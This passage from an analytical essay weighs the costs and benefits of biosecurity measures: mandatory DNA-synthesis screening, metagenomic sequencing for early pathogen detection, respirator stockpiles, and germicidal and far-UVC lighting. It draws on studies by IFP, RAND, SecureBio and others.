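IFP is more pessimistic about partial coverage. It concludes that roughly 80 percent of sellers worldwide must screen to reduce the risk meaningfully, though it calls this figure a target rather than a threshold. IFP worked with the biosecurity expert Rocco Casagrande to model an attacker who may give up at the outset, find a seller that doesn't screen, or get past one that does. An attacker who is refused can try again unless the police intervene. In this model, patchy screening achieves almost nothing, and the risk starts to fall rapidly only when coverage passes 50 to 60 percent. IFP provides the model only on request, so readers can't easily check this result.

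Adding coverage stops more attackers when coverage is already high. Suppose screening works 90 percent of the time and an attacker tries three sellers chosen at random. All three attempts would fail less than 1 percent of the time if 20 percent of sellers screen, 9 percent of the time if half do, 37 percent if 80 percent do and 73 percent if all do. Most of these attackers would still succeed at 80 percent coverage, so IFP relies on deterrence and arrests for much of the benefit.

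IFP compares screening to LoJack, a hidden device that let American police track stolen cars. Car theft fell sharply in cities that introduced it, although fewer than 2 percent of cars had one, because thieves couldn't tell which cars those were. IFP therefore opposes publishing lists of sellers that screen. The comparison is imperfect because LoJack led the police directly to thieves, while the sellers RAND interviewed didn't know whom to contact in the EU about a suspicious order or what authorities did with the reports. A screening law would deter attackers more if it also created somewhere to send those reports, as RAND proposes.

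Estimates of current screening coverage depend on whether one counts orders or companies. According to RAND, five companies earn 45 to 50 percent of global gene synthesis revenue, and all five belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members commit to screening. But the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science lists about 1,000 companies in 81 countries and could confirm screening at only 69. The share of orders screened matters more for accidents, because honest customers choose suppliers on price and quality, while the number of companies that don't screen matters more for attackers who shop around.

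IFP counts roughly 200 sellers of gene-length DNA, 11 percent of them in the EU, 25 percent in the United States and 33 percent in China. An EU law alone could therefore raise worldwide coverage by at most 11 percentage points. On IFP's curve, this would achieve little unless coverage elsewhere was already above half. Laws in all three places would bring coverage to 69 percent if every seller complied. Reaching 80 percent would require other countries to pass laws or more of their companies to screen voluntarily.

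RAND finds a larger effect partly because it considers only attackers who would otherwise buy on the EU market, and assumes that some of them couldn't import what they need. It also assumes the law would penalize buyers in the EU who order from unscreened foreign sellers. The share of attackers who can import is among the ten assumptions that most affect RAND's estimate of the benefits. If nearly all of them could import easily, the case for an EU law would rest mainly on preventing accidents.

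Each country's screening law is worth more if other countries act too. RAND reports that in the UK study, the net benefit to Britain rises sixfold if screening improves worldwide. For the EU, RAND estimates that benefits would be about 50 percent higher if international companies extended their European checks to customers elsewhere. The scenarios differ, but a small market probably gains relatively more from other countries' laws because it can close off few sellers by itself. Many sellers have no screening law to follow, and *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) finds that this is common in low- and middle-income countries, often because governments there have not yet taken up the issue.

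AI could also make the checks themselves less effective. IFP describes a study in *Science* in which AI protein-design tools produced sequences that screening software missed. Developers have since updated the software, and in laboratory tests, a few harmless proteins redesigned in the same way didn't reliably keep their function. RAND assumes that screening will keep up with such methods, and IFP considers them a less urgent problem than low coverage.

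### The law in 2026

No general screening mandate was in force in the EU, the United States or the UK by June 2026. The European Commission proposed one in December 2025 as part of the Biotech Act, a regulation that would apply directly in every member state. When RAND published its study in March 2026, negotiators had not settled the scope of the rules or how to enforce them.

In the United States, a 2024 framework from the Biden administration required recipients of federal research money to buy synthetic DNA only from companies that screen orders. A company's own declaration that it screened was enough. In May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework. They had not released a new version by June 2026, according to IFP.

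Sources disagree about what the rules require in the meantime. Hovde and colleagues say companies serving federally funded researchers must already screen to comply with Trump's order. Transformer's *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination* also describes federal funding as conditional on screening under both Biden and Trump. RAND, however, says the Trump administration rescinded the Biden requirement. This affects any cost-benefit estimate, because a new law would add less if many sellers already had to screen.

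In February 2026, Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, which would require DNA sellers to check both orders and customers regardless of who funds the research. Hovde and colleagues expect a US law to be at least as cost-effective as a British one, since larger companies can spread fixed costs over more orders. They don't calculate a separate cost-effectiveness ratio for the United States.

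The British government published voluntary screening guidance in October 2024, and IFP reports that the government's biological security strategy names mandatory screening as a priority. A member of the House of Lords asked what the government made of the UK study. In a written answer of February 11, 2026, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Genetics* (2026), the minister Lord Vallance said that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience had presented the analysis to the science department (DSIT) in January, and that the department was monitoring uptake of the voluntary guidance and assessing its effectiveness. He did not dispute the estimate of £3.50 per £1 or promise a law. DSIT and RAND Europe have also invited users of synthetic DNA to take a survey about screening.

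An open letter on June 3, 2026 added to the pressure for legislation. HEAL Security's *Open Letter* (2026) describes the signatories as life scientists, technologists, national security experts and former White House officials. They include David Baker, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Broad support may help a law pass, but it is weak evidence that mandatory screening is cost-effective, and AI companies would bear almost none of the cost.

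*In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* asks legislators to cover the machines that make DNA as well as orders for it. A laboratory with its own benchtop synthesizer doesn't need to order every sequence from a seller, at home or abroad. IFP says few of these machines are in use today but they will be able to make longer sequences. RAND's estimate covers only DNA from commercial sellers, so its ratio of 6 includes neither the cost of regulating the machines nor the risk of leaving them unregulated.

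## What does early detection by sequencing buy?

Screening DNA orders can't help once a pathogen is spreading. The next chance to limit the harm is to detect the outbreak while few people are infected. Standard laboratory tests are bad at detecting new pathogens. A PCR test uses probes that stick only to the genetic material of a virus chosen in advance, so a patient with an unknown virus may test negative.

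Metagenomic sequencing can detect a pathogen that nobody is specifically testing for. A laboratory breaks all the DNA and RNA in a sample into short fragments and sequences them. Software compares the resulting sequences, called reads, with databases of known organisms and flags unusual ones for review. A read might look like it came from a distant relative of influenza, or it might join pieces of two organisms that don't belong together, which can be a sign of genetic engineering.

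A sewage sample covers a whole city, but hardly any of the genetic material in it comes from the virus. A nasal swab from an infected person contains far more virus, but someone infected has to be among the people swabbed. If 1 in 10,000 people carry a virus, a team that swabs 1,000 people a day will find a carrier about once every ten days. Hospital patients are more likely to be infected, but only if the infection makes people ill.

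### Why rare viruses are expensive to find

The most detailed public cost model for wastewater comes from the Nucleic Acid Observatory, a project that started at MIT and is now part of the biosecurity organization SecureBio. *Inferring the sensitivity of wastewater metagenomic sequencing for early detection of viruses*, by Grimm, Kaufman and colleagues, combines sewage data from four earlier studies with estimates of how many local people had each of 11 viruses to predict what fraction of sequencing reads will come from a virus at a given level of infection. When 1 percent of people catch SARS-CoV-2 in a week, between 1 in 4 million and 1 in 2.6 billion reads come from it, depending on the study.

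In these cost estimates, a virus counts as detected once 100 of its reads have turned up, and this threshold is used to calculate how much sequencing a site needs each week. The table gives the yearly cost for one site, by the share of local people who have caught the virus when the system detects it.

| Type of virus | Found at 1% | Found at 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| Spreads like norovirus, through feces | $52,000 to $141,000 | $141,000 to $5.9 million |
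| Like SARS-CoV-2 | $144,000 to $11.8 million | $2 million to over $1 billion |
| Like SARS-CoV-2, with enrichment | $69,000 to $101,000 | $69,000 to $287,000 |

The ranges reflect differences between the sewage studies, which Grimm and colleagues attribute partly to the sewers and partly to laboratory methods. Finding a virus that is a hundredth as prevalent takes about a hundred times as many reads, but the cost usually rises less because larger sequencing machines are cheaper per read.

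Enrichment uses probes to pull out the genetic material of chosen viruses before sequencing. It looks like good value, but the probes in these studies cover only about 40 known respiratory viruses. They might catch a modified version of one of those but could miss a virus designed to look unfamiliar. The study with the highest costs also didn't use enrichment, so the last two rows aren't directly comparable.

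A better source of samples can cut the cost without narrowing the search. Viruses made up 13 times as large a share of the genetic material in aircraft wastewater as in city sewage, according to SecureBio's *Metagenomic sequencing of composite airplane wastewater for surveillance of emerging viruses*. If 1 in 1,000 people have SARS-CoV-2, sequencing enough to detect it costs about $1,000 with city sewage and about $75 with aircraft wastewater. This result is preliminary.

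Other viruses are harder to find. *Scaling the NAO's Stealth Pathogen Early-Warning System* estimates that it would take three runs a week on one of the largest sequencing machines to detect a virus that sheds like influenza A before 2 percent of people have been infected.

The 100-read rule probably makes detection look easier than it would be, because it depends on someone being able to tell which reads belong to the virus. That is straightforward for norovirus but might not be for a virus nobody has seen before.

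### What a national system would cost

Two proposals for the United States estimate the cost of a whole network. *Threat Net* (Sharma, Pannu and colleagues, 2023) proposes sequencing samples from patients with symptoms in hospital emergency departments. IFP wants the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) to use samples that the agency and commercial laboratories already collect, along with new ones from airports.

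| Proposal | Yearly cost | When it would find a new virus |
|---|---|---|
| Threat Net, in hospitals covering 30% of Americans | $400 million to $800 million | 95% chance after 79 infections and 10 emergency visits |
| IFP: nasal swabs at 20 airports | $44 million | Before 0.015% of air travelers have caught it |
| IFP: aircraft wastewater at six airports | $10 million | Before 0.04% of travelers have caught it |
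| IFP: respiratory samples that tested negative by PCR | $26 million | No figure |

IFP's full budget is up to $100 million a year. Shulman and Thornley's package included a far more ambitious wastewater network at about $12 billion a year. The current program is much smaller than either. CBS News reports that the CDC tests aircraft wastewater at only four airports.

Threat Net's 79 infections, which look far better than the airport figures, come from a simulation of a virus that behaves like SARS-CoV-2. They imply that about one in eight infected people had already gone to an emergency department. The network would do much worse against a virus that rarely put people in hospital. The network's cost could fall. Convergent Research's *Towards ubiquitous metagenomic sequencing* sets a target of under $10 and under an hour for a routine clinical test on a future device.

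In all these estimates, the virus counts as detected once the system has found it, even if no one has confirmed the result or decided what to do about it.

### Turning days into lives

The value of a warning depends on how fast the outbreak grows. As an example with invented numbers, suppose the number of people who have caught a virus doubles every five days, and without sequencing the government would respond once the total reached 1.6 million. Suppose also that the response works well enough to hold the final total to three times the number when the response begins, and that 10 percent of infected people die.

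| Extra warning | Doublings avoided | Infections when the response starts | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.6 million | 480,000 |
| 5 days | 1 | 800,000 | 240,000 |
| 10 days | 2 | 400,000 | 120,000 |
| 20 days | 4 | 100,000 | 30,000 |

The first five days of lead save 240,000 lives, and the last ten save 90,000. Each further doubling time of lead saves half as many people as the one before, so a cheap system that gives a modest lead can be a better buy than one that finds the virus as early as possible. The exception is an outbreak caught while it is small enough for health workers to trace every case and stop it completely. Threat Net is designed for this case, which the table leaves out.

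Detecting the virus earlier saves no lives if the government still waits for 1.6 million infections before it responds. Every row would then show 480,000 deaths. A response that only slows the virus may also save few people, because many of those it protects will catch the virus later. Slowing the virus helps more if the extra time lets people get respirators or vaccines.

Laboratory delays reduce the early warning that sequencing provides. SecureBio says its system takes 14 days from collecting a sample to a usable result. The fastest result so far took seven days, for a measles case in March 2026, according to SecureBio (2026). The OpenAI Foundation has given SecureBio $17.2 million, partly to cut the turnaround to three days. In the example, infections grow sevenfold in 14 days but only about 1.5-fold in three. Deeper sequencing could make up for the slower turnaround, but a site would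 need nearly five times as many reads every week.

RAND has done the most to estimate how many lives early warning would save. *The Value of Environmental Surveillance for Pandemic Response* (Nascimento de Lima, Lim and colleagues, 2024) uses a model based on COVID-19 and finds that environmental sampling would cut deaths in the first year of a new pandemic from 149 to 132 per 100,000 people. That is an 11 percent reduction, compared with 94 percent for a 20-day lead in the example above. It would save about 57,000 lives in a population of 335 million Americans.

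The net benefit was $1,620 per person, or about $540 billion nationwide. If IFP's $100 million system did as much good, it would break even if the chance of such a pandemic were only 0.02 percent a year. But the RAND model estimates the value of the information that environmental samples provide for a pandemic response, not the value of finding an unknown virus a few weeks sooner.

### Slow and silent pathogens

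Sequencing has a bigger advantage over ordinary medicine when a disease spreads before it makes people ill. RAND (2025) calls this the silent scenario: a pathogen infects much of the population before anyone shows symptoms.

Suppose infections with a virus double every 30 days and cause no symptoms for two years. Starting from one person, the virus would infect about 17 million people before the first of them fell ill. A system that detected it once 0.01 percent of Americans were infected, or about 33,500 people, would do so after 15 months. That is nine months before the first symptoms, when about 500 times fewer people would be infected. A 14-day laboratory delay would matter little, because infections would grow by only 38 percent in that time.

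RAND's modeling supports the general point. Demarsh, Nascimento de Lima and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies to Improve Detection of Novel Pandemic Pathogens*, simulated a deployed military force to compare continuous environmental sampling with systems that start sequencing when people report symptoms or when wearable sensors detect physiological changes. Environmental sampling performed best for the original strain of SARS-CoV-2. Its lead over the symptom-based system shrank when the disease spread faster, progressed faster after infection or caused symptoms in more of those infected.

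A silent pathogen could still be hard to find in sewage. Several viruses that cause long-lasting infections, including hepatitis C and herpes simplex, produced no sequencing reads in some of the studies that Grimm and colleagues analyzed. Detecting a virus like these might require other kinds of samples, and SecureBio ranks donated blood high among the ones to add after wastewater and swabs.

Early detection also requires much more sequencing than anyone does now. RAND recommends 145 billion short reads a day from wastewater at ten major international airports, along with nasal swabs from 10,000 volunteers. At an assumed $1,000 per billion reads, the wastewater reads alone would cost about $53 million a year. The daily wastewater volume is at least six times what SecureBio plans to reach with its new grant.

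### The cost of false alarms

Wastewater contains a lot of unusual genetic material that poses no danger. In November 2025, downstream of an international airport, SecureBio and its partners found a mumps virus that didn't match the circulating strains or the vaccine used in the United States. It exactly matched a vaccine used abroad, so it probably came from a recently vaccinated traveler. Grimm and colleagues couldn't rule out that some of the apparent HIV in their data was laboratory material made from parts of similar viruses.

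Checking such findings takes experts' time. As SecureBio processed more samples, its reviewers risked being overwhelmed by flagged reads. It then had frontier AI models do the first check, which cut the human workload by about 80 percent. That makes AI useful for defense here, but the saving is worthwhile only if the models rarely dismiss a real threat.

Because catastrophic outbreaks are rare, even a very accurate system would produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 100 sites each take one sample a day and 1 sample in 10,000 wrongly triggers an official alert, which makes between three and four false alerts a year. If a real engineered outbreak came once a century, there would be about 365 false alerts for each real one. Investigating the false alerts at $2 million each would add about $7 million a year, which is small next to IFP's budget. But if one in ten led officials to impose travel restrictions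 costing $500 million, the false alerts would cost about $180 million a year, more than the whole system costs.

Officials could wait for stronger evidence, such as 1,000 reads instead of 100. That would require either ten times as much sequencing or waiting until about ten times as many people had caught the virus, which takes about 17 days in an outbreak that doubles every five days. Taking a second sample is often a cheaper check, and for a slow virus the delay does little harm.

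Someone also has to decide whether to respond. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2026) describes a scenario in which sewage from three American cities contains a sequence that differs by 15 percent from known influenza strains, and an AI system flags it as a possible new threat. The data arrive within 24 hours, but it is unclear who would interpret them, what threshold would trigger a response and who would have the authority to act. A few false alarms could make officials slower to act on a real threat.

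### What a life saved would cost

None of these studies gives a cost per life saved in a catastrophic pandemic. Calculating one would require the yearly chance of such an outbreak, how much earlier sequencing would detect it than the first doctor to notice something, here or abroad, and the chance that officials would act on the warning. It would also require the number of lives an earlier response would save and the cost of false alarms. The published cost models mostly cover the cost of finding the virus. SecureBio and IFP both cite AI as a reason to spend more, but neither estimates how much AI raises the chance of an outbreak.

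In the invented outbreak, a 20-day lead saves 450,000 lives. If such an outbreak has a 0.1 percent chance of happening each year, the expected benefit is 450 lives a year, provided that the lead is real and officials always act on it. If they act on it a quarter of the time, IFP's $100 million system saves about 110 lives a year at roughly $900,000 each. At $10 million per statistical life, the system breaks even if a warning leads to useful action just over 2 percent of the time. The $12 billion network in Shulman and Thornley's package would not break even if officials acted on every warning, because it would have to save nearly three times as many lives as the 450 expected each year.

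## Are respirator stockpiles and germicidal light worth their cost?

An early warning helps only if people can then protect themselves, and a vaccine against a new pathogen may take months. Physical barriers can be ready sooner. A filter that catches small airborne particles catches them whatever virus they carry and wherever it came from.

Andrew Snyder-Beattie, co-author of the extinction estimates discussed earlier, went on to lead biosecurity grantmaking at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). In a 2025 podcast interview with Rob Wiblin, he said that attackers can have a huge cost advantage over defenders who rely on vaccines. After September 11, 2001, the US government spent well over $1 billion on enough smallpox vaccine for the whole population, while a researcher made a similar virus for about $100,000. Barriers favor the defender because a microbe can't get through a wall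 and is too small to shield itself from heat, chemicals or ultraviolet light.

AI could help an attacker design a virus that escapes existing vaccines, but designing one that passes through a good filter would be much harder. So if AI raises the number of attacks (N), the share of risk that barriers remove (R) should fall less than it does for many other defenses. Barriers protect much less against diseases spread by insects or food. Snyder-Beattie expects AI to make dangerous pathogens easier to create, but his cost figures for masks don't depend on that.

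### Fifty cents a year

An elastomeric respirator filters out about 99 percent of incoming particles, a protection factor of 100. In the 80,000 Hours transcript, Snyder-Beattie says that he could wear one for six months without changing the filters and that it keeps for 20 years in storage. He hopes to bring the price down to $10, or even $5.

A $10 mask that lasts 20 years costs 50 cents a year. Stockpiling one for each of 335 million Americans would cost $3.35 billion, or about $168 million a year. At a value of a statistical life of $10 million, the benefits exceed the cost if the stockpile saves an expected 17 lives a year. Snyder-Beattie compares the cost with the roughly $10 billion a year the United States spends on missile defense.

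| Stockpile | Total cost | Cost per year over 20 years | Expected lives per year to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 million masks at $10, for essential workers | $300 million | $15 million | 1.5 |
| A $5 mask for every American | $1.7 billion | $84 million | 8 |
| A $10 mask for every American | $3.35 billion | $168 million | 17 |
| Adequate equipment for the United States, according to Kevin Esvelt | $20 billion | $1 billion | 100 |

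These figures leave out interest, which matters because the government would pay for the whole stockpile at the start and get the protection over two decades. At a discount rate of 3 percent, the $10 masks cost the equivalent of about $225 million a year and have to save 23 lives a year to justify their cost. At 7 percent, they have to save 32.

The masks need to save only 17 lives a year on average to break even. The hypothetical outbreak in the sequencing example would kill 480,000 Americans and has a 0.1 percent chance of happening each year, so the expected loss is 480 lives a year. The masks would break even if they prevented 3.5 percent of those deaths.

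The masks would prevent far fewer than 99 percent. Someone who wears a mask for 80 percent of their exposure time still breathes in about 21 percent of the particles, which lowers the protection factor from 100 to about 5. Snyder-Beattie concedes that the masks make it hard to talk, look a bit scary and collect condensation. He also says that two people wearing masks get a combined factor of 10,000, because the air between them passes through two filters. The combined factor requires masks that filter exhaled air, but many current models release it unfiltered through a valve.

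An analyst should also count only the lives the stockpile would save beyond those that masks bought during the outbreak would save. If factories could supply everyone after six months, the stockpile's benefit comes from the protection it provides during those six months. Those months may be the most important, but the masks have to reach people while most are still uninfected.

### Why Esvelt's figure is six times higher

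Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, has said that adequate protective equipment for the United States would cost $20 billion. That is about $60 per person, compared with Snyder-Beattie's figure of $10.

Current prices could explain much of the gap. One informal estimate for the EU, based on prices from online shops, puts a mask with spare filters at about €60. The $10 price is a target that depends on large orders and cheaper manufacturing. It also covers only one set of filters, but a two-year pandemic would require four sets if each lasts six months.

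Fit and distribution also add to the cost. A mask that leaks at the edges doesn't give a protection factor of 100, so a stockpile needs several sizes and people need to learn how to check the seal. Someone has to rent warehouses and deliver the masks, perhaps when many drivers are ill or afraid to leave home. Some workers may need more than a simple mask for "adequate" protection. Powered respirators, which use a fan to blow filtered air into a hood or mask, are easier to wear for long shifts but much more expensive. How much each item contributes to the $20 billion is a guess.

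Who gets a mask matters more than any of them. Snyder-Beattie suggests that philanthropists could buy 30 million masks for people who must leave home to keep power and water running. At $10 each, these would cost about a seventieth of Esvelt's figure. They might save many more lives per dollar than masks for everyone, because a failure of the water supply could kill people who are never exposed to the virus.

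At $20 billion, the stockpile would have to prevent 21 percent of the deaths in the hypothetical outbreak to break even. This is possible but far from certain. Surveys during COVID-19 found that between a quarter and three-quarters of people wore ordinary masks, depending on the country. People might be more willing to wear one if the disease were much deadlier.

### Would a plan be better than a warehouse?

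A small group of researchers who study how societies could survive global disasters compared two ways to keep essential workers safe in a pandemic that spreads extremely easily and kills a large share of those infected. The first is to stockpile elastomeric and powered respirators. The second, which is cheaper, is to pay for research and planning now so that, once a pandemic starts, the country can quickly install germicidal light and air filters, rearrange workplaces and house workers on site.

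Research and planning were an estimated 34 times as cost-effective at preventing the collapse of civilization, with a range of 8.5 to 140. Counting only philanthropic money, on the assumption that governments would redirect funds they had already set aside, raised the ratio to 47.

An AI tool supplied all the inputs. The researchers described the two options and asked it for costs, probabilities and ranges, but gave it no numbers. They found its answers reasonably sensible, partly because Esvelt's figure of $20 billion for the stockpile fell within the tool's range of $4 billion to $20 billion. The range of 8.5 to 140 shows how much the tool's guesses vary, and the true value could easily lie outside it.

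Their framing of the question also favors planning. They told the tool to count only money spent before the pandemic, reasoning that plenty would be available once it started. The tool therefore counts nearly the full cost of a stockpile but treats the lamps, filters and housing in a plan as free. A $100 million plan would be 34 times as cost-effective as a $10 billion stockpile even if it were only about a third as likely to prevent collapse.

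Once a deadly pandemic begins, workers may be scarcer than money. Stockpiled masks would only need to be delivered, but installing millions of lamps would also take factories and electricians when people are least willing to go to work.

The result also depends on the price of the masks. If 30 million masks were enough and cost $300 million, the stockpile would be 13 to 67 times cheaper than the tool assumed. That could eliminate most or all of the advantage of planning, though the cheaper stockpile would contain no powered respirators and might protect workers less well. The two options also work together, since a few months of protection from masks would give a country time to carry out the plan.

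### How light cleans the air

People can't eat or sleep in a mask, so they also need clean air indoors. Germicidal ultraviolet light damages the proteins and genetic material of viruses and bacteria until they can no longer infect anyone. It also works before anyone knows there is an outbreak, so it helps against the pathogens that sequencing is meant to find, which spread unnoticed.

Engineers measure the effect of germicidal light in equivalent air changes per hour. One air change supplies as much clean air as the room holds. If the air is well mixed, this removes only about 63 percent of the germs, because the clean air mixes with the dirty air as it enters. If an infected person keeps breathing out virus, its concentration settles at a level inversely proportional to the total number of air changes per hour. Typical American buildings have one or two. Raising the rate from two to 22 cuts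 the concentration by 91 percent. Adding another 20 cuts it by only another 4 percent of the original level, so the very high rates that some lamps reach in the laboratory matter less than they seem to.

Germicidal lamps reduce infections only in the rooms that have them. If 60 percent of infections happen in rooms with lamps and infections there fall by 91 percent, total transmission falls by 55 percent. This estimate may be too optimistic, because two people talking face to face share air before it has mixed with the rest of the room.

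Conventional germicidal lamps emit light at a wavelength of 254 nanometers, which harms eyes and skin, so installers point them at the space above people's heads and rely on the air to circulate. Far-UVC lamps emit light at about 222 nanometers. According to *Managing infectious aerosols to counter engineered pandemics*, this light barely penetrates living cells in the skin and eyes, so it can shine directly on occupied parts of a room without acute side effects.

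### What it would cost to clean America's air

Two nonprofits, 1Day Sooner and Rethink Priorities, estimated in 2023 that improving indoor air on a massive scale, through ventilation and filters as well as germicidal light, would cut the transmission of a pathogen like measles by 68 percent. Measles is one of the most contagious diseases known. If each infected person would otherwise infect 15 others, a 68 percent cut leaves nearly five, and the outbreak keeps growing. The same cut would end an outbreak in which each person would otherwise infect 2.5 others, because it leaves 0.8.

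The initial cost estimate for upgrading all commercial buildings in the United States was about $214 billion, and a later version gives a range of $120 billion to $420 billion. It is unclear whether the later range covers all buildings or only public ones. A reader pointed out that if "public" means government-owned, those buildings probably account for less than a tenth of transmission, so the benefit would be proportionally smaller. A later analysis gave a wider range for the reduction in transmission, 30 to 75 percent.

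1Day Sooner and Rethink Priorities value a 1 percent reduction in the risk of a pandemic twice as bad as COVID-19 at $200 billion. If 1 percent means one percentage point, the implied harm is $20 trillion. If it means a hundredth of the existing risk, then for the same harm, cutting a 10 percent risk to 9.9 percent would be worth $20 billion, about a tenth of the cost of the upgrade.

Snyder-Beattie cites a forecast from the Center for Global Development, a think tank, that gives an even chance of a pandemic at least as bad as COVID-19 within 25 years. This works out to about 2.7 percent a year, or 24 percent per decade. If the equipment lasts ten years and such a pandemic would do $10 trillion of harm, the expected loss over those years is $2.4 trillion. Without discounting or running costs, a $214 billion upgrade breaks even if it removes 9 percent of that loss, and a $420 billion upgrade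 if it removes 17 percent.

That is a modest requirement if the upgrade cuts transmission by a third or more. AI affects this calculation only as far as it influenced the forecast, and natural pandemics alone could justify much of the spending. The main uncertainty is whether cleaner air prevents as many infections as the models predict.

### Doubts about far-UVC

Far-UVC gets much of the attention, but in many settings it is probably not a better buy than conventional upper-room lamps, according to a 2023 review written to advise philanthropic donors. Hospitals and schools have used upper-room lamps since around the 1940s. These lamps are much cheaper than far-UVC, and technical standards for them already exist. Far-UVC has more potential because it can disinfect the air between two people talking and works in rooms with low ceilings.

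The main concerns about far-UVC in the review were long-term eye damage, effects on people with sensitive skin, and pollution. The lamps produce ozone, which reacts with other chemicals in the air to form harmful particles. One chemist roughly estimated that these particles might kill about as many people as the light would save from COVID-19. His estimate left out most other airborne diseases and all future pandemics, but the problem is serious enough that some rooms may need extra ventilation or filters, which would raise the cost.

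The reviewers estimated a chance of about 15 percent that health risks would turn society against full-room far-UVC and stop its spread. They therefore advised against rushing. A catastrophic pandemic is unlikely in any single year, so installing lamps one year sooner adds little protection, while a public backlash could block them for decades. For example, if rushing gets the lamps installed one year sooner but adds 5 percentage points to the chance of losing 30 years of protection, the expected loss is 1.5 years of protection, which is more than the year gained.

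They recommended that funders support research and advocacy for germicidal light without favoring one wavelength. A researcher from 1Day Sooner largely agreed but argued that far-UVC deserves extra research money because its market is still too small to fund rigorous safety studies.

Price is another obstacle. A far-UVC lamp costs about $1,500, and a room often needs several. People who follow the industry think the price of the current type of lamp could fall by about two-thirds at most, and that a twentyfold drop would require a new kind of emitter. A founder of one far-UVC company tells customers to buy an air purifier first.

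### A Swiss and German study with very high ratios

The most favorable published figures for far-UVC come from Matysik, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *Cost–benefit analysis of far-UVC lamps for reducing indoor infection transmission*. They modeled restaurants, offices and waiting rooms in Switzerland and Germany with CAiMIRA, software that the physics laboratory CERN developed during COVID-19 to estimate infection risk from a room's size and ventilation, the number of people and how long they stay. They converted the lamps' effect into extra air changes by scaling up results from small-chamber experiments to larger rooms.

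The team ran the model with and without lamps for a normal 22-week winter, a four-week wave of a disease like COVID-19, and an eight-week wave of a worse disease. They scaled the infections avoided in each room up to the whole country, then added up the savings in health care, working days and QALYs. The costs covered buying, installing, running and maintaining the lamps. The study does not address AI.

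The pandemic ratios apply only if the pandemic happens. Comparing them with the winter ratios requires multiplying them by the probability of a pandemic during the period the costs cover. The last three rows of the table show the results for one year.

| Benefit-cost ratio | Germany | Switzerland |
|---|---|---|
| Normal winter | 10 to 110 | 30 to 290 |
| COVID-like wave, if it happens | 30 to 190 | 65 to 430 |
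| Severe wave, if it happens | 1,000 to 9,000 | 2,300 to 20,500 |
| Severe wave with a 1% chance per year | 10 to 90 | 23 to 205 |
| Severe wave with a 0.1% chance per year | 1 to 9 | 2 to 21 |
| Severe wave with a 0.01% chance per year | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.2 to 2 |

If the yearly chance of a severe pandemic is 0.1 percent, protection against one roughly covers the cost of the germicidal lamps even in the least favorable case, but it adds less than a tenth to their value in an ordinary winter. The two benefits are about equal when the yearly chance is a little over 1 percent. Protection against a COVID-like wave adds even less. At a yearly chance of 2.7 percent, its benefit-cost ratios fall to between 0.8 and 5 in Germany and between 2 and 12 in Switzerland.

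The discounted pandemic ratios could still be too high, for two reasons. First, the team may have counted only eight weeks of lamp costs for the severe wave. If so, the ratios should be divided by another 6.5, because the lamps have to stay installed for all 52 weeks of the year. Second, people would stay away from restaurants during a severe pandemic, with or without lamps.

So the economic case depends mostly on preventing colds and flu. In a talk published by Christians for Impact, lead author Sabine Matysik said that lamps in all Swiss restaurants, offices and waiting rooms would spare each person 2.46 days of illness in a normal winter. If each infection causes five days of illness, the lamps would have to prevent about one infection for every two people. Adults often catch two or three colds a year, so this is possible, but it is a large share to prevent in three types of room. When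 the moderator said the number seemed quite high, Matysik said to treat it with caution.

Her team didn't model how infections spread from one person to the next, which could bias the result in either direction. The model could underestimate the benefit because someone who avoids flu at the office won't pass it on at home. It could also overestimate the benefit, since a person who avoids a cold in a restaurant may catch the same one from a child two days later.

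The study had no outside funding and began as a way to use training days at d-fine, a consultancy. Six of its eight authors work there, and the other two work for Pour Demain, a Swiss think tank that planned to take the results to policymakers. They declare no conflict of interest, but their work shows some enthusiasm for far-UVC. d-fine's *Reducing Indoor Infections* presents it as more reliable and less intrusive than masks, and Matysik's talk ended with recommendations for governments to install it. The Danish lamp maker UV Medico now uses the study in its marketing, quoting the sick days avoided in a normal winter and the net benefits.

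If lamps returned even ten times their cost every winter, many employers should want them just for the working days saved, but few have bought any. They may not have heard of far-UVC or may worry about its safety, and Matysik mentioned long waits because a single Japanese company makes the key component. But employers' lack of interest could also mean that the estimated benefit-cost ratios are much too high.

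### What happens in real buildings

Laboratory experiments leave little doubt that ultraviolet light inactivates germs, but the evidence that it prevents infections in people is much weaker. Most of the recent trials took place in care homes, where residents are frail and spend nearly all their time indoors.

The best recent trial tested upper-room lamps in Australian care homes by switching them on and off in six-week cycles. ASCP's *Germicidal UV Lights In Common Areas Of Long Term Elder Care Facilities* (2025) reports 3.81 respiratory infections per zone of a home in each cycle with the lamps on, compared with 4.17 with them off. That 9 percent reduction was too small for the trial to distinguish from chance. A secondary analysis that pooled all the cycles found 0.32 fewer infections a week with the lamps on, but the researchers hadn't planned it in advance. They concluded that the lamps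 were a "potential adjunct" to existing precautions. The Medical Republic's *UV light tech cuts respiratory infections in aged care* reported the secondary result in its headline, while ASCP's headline reported that the lamps made no difference.

Even if the 9 percent reduction in infections is real, it points to a much lower benefit-cost ratio than the Swiss and German ones. It amounts to about three fewer infections a year in each zone. If each infection costs $1,000 and a zone needs four $1,500 lamps that last five years, the benefit is about $3,100 a year and the cost is $1,200, a ratio of 2.6. The ratio could be higher, because $1,000 may be far too low for a care home, where a respiratory infection can easily kill, and because conventional lamps cost less than the far-UVC lamps priced here.

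*The potential effectiveness of far-UVC (222 nm) in preventing infections* (Kristensen, Mogensen and colleagues, 2026) reports the one published field trial of far-UVC in care homes. The trial followed 635 residents of 12 Danish homes for six months. Ten homes carried on as usual, one had lamps in its common rooms, and one had them in common rooms and bedrooms. After adjustment for age, the home with lamps only in common rooms had 88 percent fewer hospital-treated infections. The home that also had lamps in bedrooms had only 31 percent fewer, with a plausible range from a large reduction to a doubling.

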